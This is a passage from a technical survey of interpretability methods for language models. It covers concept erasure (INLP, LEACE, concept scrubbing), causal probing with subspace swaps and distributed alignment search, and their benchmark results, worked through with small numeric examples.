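Probe accuracy does not predict how much deleting a property reduces word-prediction accuracy (rank correlation −0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but phrase boundaries clearly show that high probe accuracy does not imply the model uses a property. Probes detect phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet deleting them at this layer slightly improves word prediction.

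The comparison with random directions matters most for grammatical relations. Deleting their directions lowers accuracy by 87 percentage points, but deleting 738 random directions lowers it by 82, so most of the drop comes from removing almost all of the activation. For the 12 part-of-speech tags, deleting the chosen directions lowers accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for random ones.

In another test, BERT had to predict hidden words. Deleting the 12 tags lowered its accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. After the deletion, BERT often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so these numbers are out of date, but any network may not use a concept that can be decoded from its activations.

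### Probes that delete the wrong thing

A control that removes random directions cannot show whether INLP deleted the concept itself or something correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the concept's own features suffice for perfect accuracy. They assume that the probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest example. Such a probe gives some weight to the features for the main task if those features also separate the examples nearest to the boundary.

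For example, let m be a feature for profession and p a feature for gender. Suppose the examples (m, p) are (1, 1) and (−1, 3) for one gender, and (−1, −1) and (1, −3) for the other. A probe that uses only p classifies all four examples correctly with a margin of 1. A probe along (1, 1) also classifies them all correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so training selects the second probe.

Suppose an activation is (m, p), where m encodes profession and p encodes gender. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) changes m to (m − p)/2, so a profession classifier that uses only the first coordinate now depends on gender, which it didn't before. For someone with m = 1 and p = 3, that coordinate changes from 1 to −1, which reverses the predicted profession. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can delete everything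 in the activations.

One test of amnesic probing used classifiers trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. Removing the concept should then have no effect. But on a synthetic task, INLP eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance, and did so faster when the concept and the task were more strongly correlated. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where the concept was the presence of negation, accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the concept.

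Stopping INLP early does not solve the problem. On the synthetic task where the labels agreed 80% of the time, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to fall, it already depended more on the concept than it had before INLP. Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which retrains the network so that a probe fails, and found that it could make a classifier start using a concept it had ignored. They recommend checking that any removal method does not change a classifier that already ignores the concept.

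### Adversarial erasure and LEACE

RLACE, a method from 2022, looks for a single small deletion instead of removing one probe after another. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a linear transformation of limited rank trained to prevent that. Training alternates between improving the predictor and changing the transformation to raise the predictor's loss. Unlike the adversarial training that Kumar and colleagues tested, RLACE leaves the network's weights unchanged.

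In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced this game with a formula. Their goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. This has to hold for every convex loss, including squared error and the loss of logistic regression. For a convex loss, the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

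They prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance between the activation and the label. In one direction, suppose that every class has the same mean activation μ. For a linear predictor w·h + b, convexity gives

average loss in a class ≥ loss at the class's average prediction = loss at w·μ + b.

Since w·μ + b is the same for every class, the predictor does no better than a constant.

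For the other direction, take logistic regression with a label y that is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The best constant prediction gives every example the probability p, the share of plurals. If the probe starts from this constant, with all weights at zero, the derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights is

average of (p − y)·h = −Cov(h, y).

If Cov(h, y) is not zero, moving a linear probe's weights a small step from zero along it lowers the loss below that of the best constant prediction. Guardedness therefore requires Cov(h, y) = 0. Because this covariance is a multiple of the difference between the class means, the means must be equal.

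A matrix A changes the covariance to A·Cov(h, y), so it erases the concept from linear probes exactly when it sends this covariance vector to zero. Many matrices do this. LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It has three steps:

1. Whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that all directions have variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
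2. Project out the direction of the covariance with the label.
3. Reverse the whitening.

As a formula,

r(h) = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ),

where W is the whitening matrix, μ is the mean activation and Q is the orthogonal projection onto W·Cov(h, y). If W has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place. With several classes, Q covers one covariance vector per class.

Whitening lets LEACE remove the concept with a smaller average change to the activations. This is possible because the guardedness condition determines which direction is removed, but not where the activations end up. In the earlier example, with class means (0, 0) and (2, 0) and a within-class correlation of 0.8, the covariance with the label points along the first coordinate. An orthogonal projection around the mean sets that coordinate to 1 for every example. LEACE sets it to 1 + 0.8·h2, the best linear estimate of the first coordinate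 from the second. The second coordinate carries no linear information about the class, so neither does this estimate. The projection moves the activation (3, 1) to (1, 1), while LEACE moves it to (1.8, 1). The average squared change is 2 for the projection and 1.36 for LEACE.

On the BERT biographies, only LEACE reduced a gender probe to chance accuracy with a small change to the activations. RLACE came close but was about a hundred times slower, and INLP did not come close. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% after erasure, and refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised it to 78.1%.

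### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit LEACE, as the leakage on new speakers showed. It also applies only to linear probes. Suppose the activations for one class are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for the other are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), all equally common. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But the product of the two coordinates is +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, so a probe that can multiply them identifies the class every time.

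Even linear classifiers can extract some information. A rule that separates (1, 1) from the other three points is right 75% of the time. A linear probe trained to minimise a convex loss would not find this rule, because accuracy is not a convex loss and the probe's best prediction is a constant.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use four clusters like these to show how an ordinary classifier can recover an erased concept. They prove that if a later classifier has only two possible outputs, its decisions cannot reveal a guarded two-valued concept, under certain assumptions about the predictors. But a classifier with four outputs can assign one to each quadrant, so the highest of its linear scores reveals the quadrant and therefore the concept. A language model also chooses the next token from many linear scores, so erasing a concept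 from its last layer does not guarantee that its output is independent of the concept.

Methods that try to stop non-linear probes from detecting a concept have had limited success. Belrose and colleagues report that methods based on one kernel, a fixed non-linear comparison between activations, do not generalise well to other kernels. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every non-linear probe without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. Information about a concept could in principle be encrypted in the activations, so finding all of it could be as hard as breaking the encryption.

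### Erasing one concept without another

Correlated concepts cause problems even when linear erasure works perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that share activations from chest X-rays so that others can diagnose a collapsed lung. The activations should not reveal whether a patient has a chest tube. But chest tubes are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the diagnosis itself is evidence about whether the patient has one.

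Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of those without. If an erasure method makes the tube unreadable within each diagnosis, patients with the same diagnosis have the same mean activation, whether or not they have a tube. Call these means m1 for a collapsed lung and m0 for all other patients. The difference between the means of all patients with and without a tube is then

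(0.8·m1 + 0.2·m0) − (0.2·m1 + 0.8·m0) = 0.6·(m1 − m0).

LEACE makes this difference zero, which here requires m1 = m0, so a linear probe cannot detect the collapsed lung either. An erasure method that keeps the diagnosis linearly readable can therefore hide the tube across all patients or within each diagnosis, but not both. He et al. prove this for any two associated binary labels.

Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the concept's differences within each diagnosis but leaves what the diagnosis itself reveals about the concept. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. Within each diagnosis, the tube was about as readable as it had been after LEACE. They also tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. In all four vision models, the erased attribute remained readable among images with the same value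 of the other attribute. SPLINCE, another erasure method, makes the concept unreadable overall while preserving the covariance between the activation and the task label. By the same proof, it must leave the concept readable among examples with the same task label if the concept and the label are associated.

When the concept and the task are correlated, LEACE can remove some of the task's own signal along with the concept, so performance can fall even if the network never used the concept. Researchers can partly avoid this by estimating the covariance on data where the concept and the task are independent.

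Training can also prepare a network for having a concept deleted later. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small networks to reproduce colours and used about 83 labelled examples, out of 96,064, to pull red towards a chosen dimension. Deleting that dimension's weights removed red but also damaged cyan. Training the networks to keep other colours out of that dimension fixed this, and deletion then raised the error on red from 0 to 0.34 without affecting the other colours reported. These networks had only four or five internal dimensions, so the result shows that selective deletion is possible but may not carry over to language models.

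### Compensation by later layers

After an experimenter deletes a concept at one layer, later layers can rebuild it from non-linear traces, other token positions or related information. For example, if the experimenter deletes a word's part of speech at an early layer, later layers may still be able to recompute it from the word itself.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether later layers recover a deleted concept by deleting part of speech at one layer of BERT and training new probes on the later ones. When the words were visible, deletion in one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, while deletion in the upper layers lowered it by 17 to 46. When the words were hidden, deletion at the second layer reduced the accuracy of all later probes to between 33% and 42%, not far above the 32% from guessing. Later layers therefore don't always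 recover part of speech, and whether they do seems to depend on what else the network can use. Even when probes can read part of speech again, the later layers may not use it.

A network can also be robust to a deletion without rebuilding what was deleted. If its output is the sign of h1 + h2 and both coordinates equal c, deleting either one leaves the output unchanged. Testing each coordinate separately would suggest that neither matters, but deleting both makes the output independent of c.

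Concept scrubbing addresses compensation by applying LEACE at every layer. It works through the layers in order, because each deletion changes the activations that later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the method, used it to remove part-of-speech information from two families of language models and measured the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Their comparison includes SAL, an erasure method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates, and a baseline that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency.

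| Model | Intact | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that these models, all from 2023, rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. LEACE and SAL remove the same linear information, so the difference between their results shows how much the estimated effect depends on the method. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than the frequency baseline, which ignores context. Losing only part of speech should not hurt a model that much, so the deletion probably also disrupted other computations.

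The removal method also affects which layer seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with the input words unmasked, LEACE removed 17 dimensions per layer and reduced performance most at layer 11, while INLP removed 360 and reduced it most at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP but found the largest drop at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions.

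### Information in a subspace

Correlations also make it hard to judge whether a deletion succeeded. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. Suppose one axis of the activation encodes singular or plural and another encodes which verb it is. Deleting the number axis is the correct way to remove number, but the verb axis still reveals the number perfectly, because in this model "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. The activation still contains 0.88 bits of information about number, as much as before. Reducing that to zero would require deleting the verb as well.

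This method treats the subspace and its complement as independent. It takes the part in the concept subspace from one context and the part in the complement from another, chosen at random, and combines them into a new activation, from which the model computes next-word probabilities. In the example, the verb "go" is now paired with both singular and plural values, giving "goes" and "go", so the verb no longer reveals the number. The information is calculated from the model's own predictions, so no probe is needed.

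Guerner and colleagues define four measures on these recombined activations, each expressed as a share of the information in the original activation. They resemble the four probe-based measures described earlier, although "containment" here means something different. The table shows their results for the grammatical number of English verbs, using a one-dimensional subspace found with LEACE. Each measure is ideally 1.

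| Measure | What it checks | Similar probe measure | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The complement has no information about number | Leakage | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Encapsulation | The subspace has all the information about number | Retention | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Containment | The subspace has no other information about the next word | Purity | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Stability | The complement keeps all other information about the next word | Interference | 1.00 | 1.05 |

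A single direction holds about half of the information about number, and roughly a quarter remains in the complement. Deleting the direction leaves other information almost intact. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the erasure was incomplete because spurious correlations affected LEACE or because number is encoded non-linearly.

The direction was nevertheless enough to control the verb form. Replacing its value with one from a singular or plural context made both models choose the matching form almost as reliably as they had chosen the correct one before the replacement. The same procedure failed for grammatical gender in a small French model, where erasure was 0.57 and encapsulation was 0.34.

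Guerner and colleagues acknowledge that recombined activations may never occur in normal use. The measures are therefore suitable for testing what a subspace can do, but they do not show how much information it carries on real text.

### Comparing deletions with edited reviews

To check whether deleting a concept gives the right effect, researchers need to measure that effect another way. CEBaB, a benchmark that Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, lets them do this for restaurant reviews. People edited the reviews to change the opinion on one aspect, such as food or service, and left the rest alone. The resulting change in a sentiment classifier's output is the reference effect, which researchers can compare with the change caused by deleting the concept from the classifier's activations.

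Guerner and colleagues compared several estimates with these reference effects. The table shows the error in the effect's direction when the classifiers predicted ratings from one to five stars. An error of 0 means the estimated changes in the output point in the same direction as the real changes, and an error of 1 means they are perpendicular to the real changes.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
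|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| LEACE | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Replacing the value in the LEACE subspace | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Best other method in CEBaB | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

LEACE deletes concepts more cleanly than INLP, but it estimates the direction of their effects less accurately in two of the three classifiers. In GPT-2, neither method gives useful information about the direction. These estimates are poor partly because deleting an opinion about the food is a different change from making a positive opinion negative. Replacing the concept's value, the subject of the next section, is closer to what the editors did and greatly reduces LEACE's error in BERT and RoBERTa.

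These classifiers are old, and CEBaB covers only four aspects of one kind of text. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, provides edited texts for a much larger set of linguistic tasks.

### The toy network

The toy network has activation (c, c, 0) and output z = h1 + 2·h3. The table shows the effect of deleting one direction when c = +1.

| Deleted direction | Remaining activation | z | Is c still readable? |
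|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| h1 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | yes |
| h2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | yes |
| h3 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | yes |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | no |

Deletion is the first method here that gives the right result for all three coordinates without further adjustment. Deleting h1 removes the whole effect of c on the output, even though a probe can still decode c perfectly from h2. Deleting h2 or h3 does not change the output.

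However, this requires the experimenter to try the right axes. INLP and LEACE both remove the direction in the last row, because the labels differ along it. This shows that the output depends on c, but not that it depends on only one of the two copies.

The methods differ when there is noise. Suppose again that h1 and h2 have independent noise with variances 1 and ¼, so that the best probe weights them in the ratio 1 to 4. After one round of INLP, the average of z is still 0.71 for plural and −0.71 for singular, because the projection removes mostly h2. A second round reduces z to 0. LEACE brings both averages to 0 in a single step, but it changes z to 0.8·(h1 − h2), so the output now depends on h2, which had no effect on it in the original network.

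## Swapping a concept between two inputs

An interchange intervention changes a concept from one value to another instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies part of an activation from one run into the other.

### One swap, step by step

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, use sentence pairs such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". The next word should be "is" in one case and "are" in the other. To test whether the activation at "near" carries the subject's number, an experimenter can take the singular sentence as the base and the plural one as the source:

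1. Run the network on the source and record the activation at "near" in one layer.
2. Run the network on the base, and replace part of the activation at the same place with the recorded values.
3. Let the later layers finish, and measure how far the log odds of "are" against "is" have moved.

For a subspace swap, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base).

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, so the new activation has the source's part in the subspace and the base's part in the complement. For example, let P have the single column (1, 1)/√2, with h_base = (3, 1) and h_source = (0, 6). The difference h_source − h_base is (−3, 5), and its projection onto the subspace is (1, 1). Adding this projection to h_base gives the new activation, (4, 2).

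If the subspace is the whole space, the swap replaces the entire activation, which is called whole-state patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses it as the reference for learned subspaces because it involves no training. When two sentences have the same length, patching every position of one layer gives exactly the total effect, since the later layers receive what they would have received from the source. Patching one position can give a smaller effect. In a film review where base and source differed in two words, patching either word alone at an early layer moved the output about half as far as patching the whole layer.

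Unlike deletion and steering, a swap gives the concept a value that the network computed on another input, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength. Suppose activations lie near 2 along a direction for grammatical number when the subject is plural and near −2 when it is singular. Deletion moves both to 0. Steering by 3 moves a singular activation to about 1 and a plural one to about 5. A swap with a plural source sets either one to about 2.

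The combination of the two parts can still be unnatural. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper also reports that three common kinds of intervention, including learned subspace swaps in a language model with 7 billion parameters, all shifted the distribution of activations. This shift does not undermine claims about behaviour if it has no effect on what the later layers compute.

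### Distributed alignment search

The subspace for a swap can come from any of the estimators described earlier, such as the mean difference. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a subspace so that swapping it has a predicted effect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it with a task about four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, that is, if (w = x) has the same truth value as (y = z). DAS has five steps:

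1. State an algorithm that solves the task. Here, variable A records whether w equals x, variable B records whether y equals z, and the answer is "true" if A and B agree.
2. Pick a variable, such as A, and choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k.
3. Generate predictions. If the base is (p, p, q, q), A and B are both true. If the source is (r, s, t, t), A is false. Running the algorithm on the base with A taken from the source changes the answer from "true" to "false".
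4. Train a rotation of the activation space. For each pair, swap the first k rotated coordinates, rotate back and let the network finish. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the predicted answer more likely, while the network's weights stay frozen.
5. Score the subspace on new pairs by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

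Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters with a small network that computes "p and q". The network rotates its two inputs by 20° to get h1 and h2, and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Suppose an experimenter tries to change p from 0 to 1 in the first case by swapping in h1 from the second. The activation becomes (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Rotating the activations by −20° first recovers p and q as separate coordinates. Swapping the p coordinate and rotating back then gives the activation for (1, 1), and the network outputs "true".

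In a network trained on the equality task, with 16 units per layer, DAS reached an IIA of 0.88 with one dimension for each variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. A search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. An algorithm that keeps only the identity of the first object also solves the task, but the IIA DAS found for that algorithm was never far above chance (about 0.5). These scores are probably a little high, because they were measured on the swaps used for training and come from the best of three runs.

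Even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as "someone in a car" follows from "someone in a taxi". A 256-dimensional subspace seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 1.00. But a further rotation split it into a part for each word, with an IIA of 0.98, so the subspace had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. When they tried to extract the first object from the equality subspace in the same way, the IIA was only about 0.51.

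In untrained networks, where DAS had no solution to find, IIA stayed at chance if the network was small. It rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a very large random network gives the search more random structure to exploit.

### Choosing the size and the place

Geiger and colleagues had to train a separate rotation for every subspace size they wanted to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with boundaries that move during training, and called the method Boundless DAS. Coordinate k of the rotated activation gets the weight

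m = σ((k − b1)/β)·σ((b2 − k)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The swap sets each coordinate to m times the source's value plus (1 − m) times the base's value. The weight m is close to 1 for coordinates between the boundaries b1 and b2 and close to 0 for those outside them. Training gradually lowers β, which makes the weight change more abruptly at the boundaries. For example, with b1 = 0 and b2 = 100, coordinate 105 has a weight of 0.38 when β is 10 and 0.007 when β is 1. At the end of training, every weight becomes 0 or 1.

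Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions per position. They asked it to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices, and it was right 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish them.

| Variable in the algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation, roughly |
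|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits as one unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The results favour the two algorithms that check limits. Where Boundless DAS found a variable, it needed 5 to 10% of the dimensions. The subspace for the lower limit, trained on one pair of prices, worked about as well on another pair (0.94 and 0.95). The subspaces for both limits reached 0.83 when irrelevant text came first and when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

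These transfer tests matter because a search this flexible can find a subspace by chance. In an untrained copy of the model, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, but the score fell to 0 in every transfer test.

Researchers must also choose the layer and token position. Wu and colleagues trained separately at each position in seven layers. HyperDAS, a 2025 method, trains a second network to search across positions (Muratore and Mathis, 2026, *Programmable Semantic Interventions*). It still needs an algorithm to supply the predicted answers, and it also needs a text description of the concept.

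### Three benchmarks

CausalGym (2024) compares methods on pairs of sentences with a grammatical contrast, such as singular and plural subjects. The methods, which include the mean difference, linear probes, principal components and DAS, all swap a subspace in the same way and differ only in how they choose P. The score is the change in the log odds. If a swap raises the odds of "are" against "is" from 1:4 to 2:1, the odds ratio is 8 and the score is its natural logarithm, 2.08. DAS gave the largest effects, often larger than whole-state patching, which raises a problem that the next section examines.

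RAVEL (2024) tests whether a swap changes one attribute of an entity and leaves the others alone. If the base is about Paris and the source is about Tokyo, swapping the subspace for "continent" should change the continent answer to Asia but leave the language answer as French. RAVEL also introduces a version of DAS that trains for both requirements at once.

MIB (2025) combines several tasks to compare methods for locating variables. In its multiple-choice task, one variable is the position of the correct option. In its addition task, the variable is whether adding the units digits carries a 1. Its version of RAVEL uses cities, and half of the test pairs ask about an attribute other than the swapped one. The table shows IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, as Muratore and Mathis report it. The last row is their own method.

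| What the method swaps | Position of the option | Carry | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 46 | 35 | 53 | 47 |
| Random subspace | 33 | 26 | 62 | 56 |
| Neurons selected by a trained mask | 66 | 47 | 68 | 58 |
| Sparse autoencoder features selected by a trained mask | 58 | 38 | 64 | 55 |
| DAS subspace | 77 | 54 | 75 | 63 |
| Subspace from programmable semantic interventions | 80 | 52 | 64 | 60 |

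DAS had the highest average of the methods in MIB itself on every multiple-choice, addition and city task in all the models tested, except for the addition carry in Gemma-2-2B, where masked neurons scored 33 and DAS scored 31. The addition scores are from the latest version of the benchmark, which differs from the conference version on that task.

The rows for the whole state and the random subspace are baselines for the others. On the city tasks, a random subspace beats the whole state because it changes very little, which is correct when the question is about another attribute, so a score of 62 for the continent is not a good result. Copying the whole state also copies information other than the variable. In one test with Gemma-2-2B, the two questions had their correct options at different positions and used different letters as labels. After the whole state was copied from the source question,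 the model chose the letter at the position of the source's correct option in 46% of cases and the source's own letter in 14%. With DAS, the figures were 77% and 5%.

IIA can also be useless when the variable does not affect the predicted answer. In another MIB task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the variable is the identity of the repeated name, swapping it should not change the answer, so an intervention that does nothing scores 100%. MIB therefore scores this task by how closely the difference between the two names' logits matches the algorithm's prediction.

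### A grammatical direction across languages

Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to find out whether multilingual models process the same grammatical contrast in the same way in different languages. They tested four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, fifteen languages and three constructions:

- number agreement, as in "The man/men near the cabinet is/are";
- gender agreement, as in "James/Mary lied because he/she";
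- questions embedded in a sentence, where "I know that she saw" needs an object but "I know what she saw" does not.

Not every language has a suitable version of each construction, so there were 12 languages for number, 13 for gender and 7 for the embedded questions.

For each language, layer and position, one study trained a single direction on pairs where the model already gave the right word. It then scored the direction on 100 new pairs by how much the swap raised the odds of the source's word relative to the base's. The crucial test applied the direction to another language. For example, a direction trained on English was swapped between the Italian phrases "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola" to see whether the odds of "sono" rose relative to "è".

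The directions transferred to other languages, where their effects were significantly larger than in two controls at every position and in every model. One control kept the sentences but replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give". The other applied a direction to a different construction, such as a number direction to gender. Number directions trained on "is" and "are" also worked for "has" and "have", so they were not tied to two particular words. The evidence was weaker for embedded questions, where the effects on new continuations were mostly not significantly larger than those on unrelated words.

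Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues used a list of syntactic features to measure the distance between languages. In a regression, each additional standard deviation of distance lowered the best odds score by between 0.32 and 1.04, depending on the construction and the position. This effect was significant in all nine cases. Model size had no significant effect of its own, and belonging to the same language family helped in only some cases.

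They expected languages with more training data to pass on more of their structure, but found only weak support for this in mGPT, the only model they studied whose training data are public. Languages that transferred strongly to others also tended to receive strong transfer, and these were the languages most similar to the rest. With so few languages, these correlations are only suggestive.

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the models have abstract mechanisms that serve many languages. The swaps support the narrower claim that one direction can control number in several languages. They do not show how the rest of the computation works, such as how a model would handle Arabic, which also marks pairs of things. Transfer is stronger between grammatically similar languages, but grammar may not be the cause. These languages also share more tokens and more related words, and the study did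 not have enough data to separate these explanations. Shared tokens cannot be the whole reason, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

### Requesting an answer without a source

DAS needs an algorithm that specifies what each swap should do. Muratore and Mathis replace this algorithm with a shorter statement, which they call a semantic program. It lists the answers the variable can produce and gives a rule for how a swap should change them.

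In one example, the question "What color are coconuts?" has four options labelled X, C, P and A, and the correct one, brown, is second. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list of answers is the four labels in order. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. Dividing these by their total, 0.85, gives the reading (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). Now suppose the source question has labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is correct. A swap should give the coconut question, which is the base, the source's reading. The model should then answer A, the base's fourth label, and not D.

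Training pairs questions at random and adjusts the subspace so that, after a swap, the model's distribution over the listed answers matches its distribution for the source question. Because the target is the model's own distribution, training does not require correct answers. At one site in Gemma-2-2B, with the same training budget, this method scored 90.2% on the option's position and DAS scored 91.7%. It scored lower than DAS on all the city tasks, where the model often spreads its probability across the listed answers.

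Training a subspace on the model's own distribution works better than training it on the correct answers when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on 2,241 school science questions and then swapped them between new questions. In 111 pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, it gave that wrong answer to the base question 85.9% of the time with a subspace trained on its own distribution and 72.1% of the time with one trained on the correct answers. A swap transfers what the model computed, so correct answers are a poor training target when the model makes mistakes.

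The subspace for the option's position was also tested with new labels. When the source had digits and the base had letters, the model chose the option in the source's position in more than 92% of cases after the swap. When the base had digits, it did so in fewer than half, although it answers 95% of such questions correctly. The model therefore seems to have another way of finding the answer when the labels are digits, which this subspace does not capture.

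A swap can produce only readings that some source has. To request any reading, such as an even split between two options, Muratore and Mathis add a vector inside the same subspace:

h_new = h_base + P·G·(ℓ_requested − ℓ_current).

Here ℓ lists the log odds of each answer against the last answer, and G is a trained matrix that turns a change in log odds into a change in the subspace. If the model already gives the requested distribution, the edit is zero. The method also limits the edit's length to the range of differences between ordinary activations. Training adjusts P and G together so that the subspace supports both swaps and requests for a given distribution. Compared with training for swaps alone, this lowered swap accuracy by 1.9 points and raised the success rate for requests by 7.9 points.

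Gemma-2-2B gave the requested option on 94.8% of new multiple-choice prompts. For the carry in addition, it gave the requested sum 63.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. For requests that mixed several options, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.18 when swapping in the training prompt with the closest reading, and 0.44 when leaving the activation unchanged.

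The same kind of edit also worked in subspaces found by other methods. It produced the requested option 81.7% of the time in a DAS subspace, 83.9% in one spanned by principal components and 34.2% in a random one. Principal components are found without any swaps, so being able to write an answer into a subspace is weak evidence that the network normally stores the variable there.

### The toy network

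In the toy network, the base is the input with c = −1 and the source is the input with c = +1. Their activations are (−1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the output is z = h1 + 2·h3.

| Swapped part | New activation | z | Change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| h1 | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| h2 | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| h3 | (−1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
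| Whole state | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |

Swapping h1 gives the total effect of 2, while swapping h2, the unread copy, or the coordinate that never varies gives 0. Deletion also distinguished h1 from h2, but it changed z by only 1 because it moves the concept to the midpoint between its two values. Unlike the derivative, a swap also accounts for how far the concept moves the activation. No input produces the activation (1, −1, 0), but this doesn't affect the result here because nothing reads h2.

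DAS might not find h1. Suppose the algorithm predicts "are" when c = +1 and "is" when c = −1. Any direction along which a swap moves z across 0 then has an IIA of 100%, and half of the directions in the plane of h1 and h2 meet this condition. One of them is the mean difference, which weights the unread and used copies equally. Swapping along another, 22.5° from h1, changes z by 2.41, which is more than replacing the whole input does.

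## When a swapped subspace changes the output more than it should

The last swap in the toy network changed the output by 2.41, although replacing the whole input changes it by only 2. Such results are common when researchers train the direction they swap. Swapping a trained direction can have a large effect even at a place in the network that contributes nothing to the answer on ordinary inputs. In these cases, some or all of the change comes from the way the swap combines two activations.

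### A direction made of two unrelated parts

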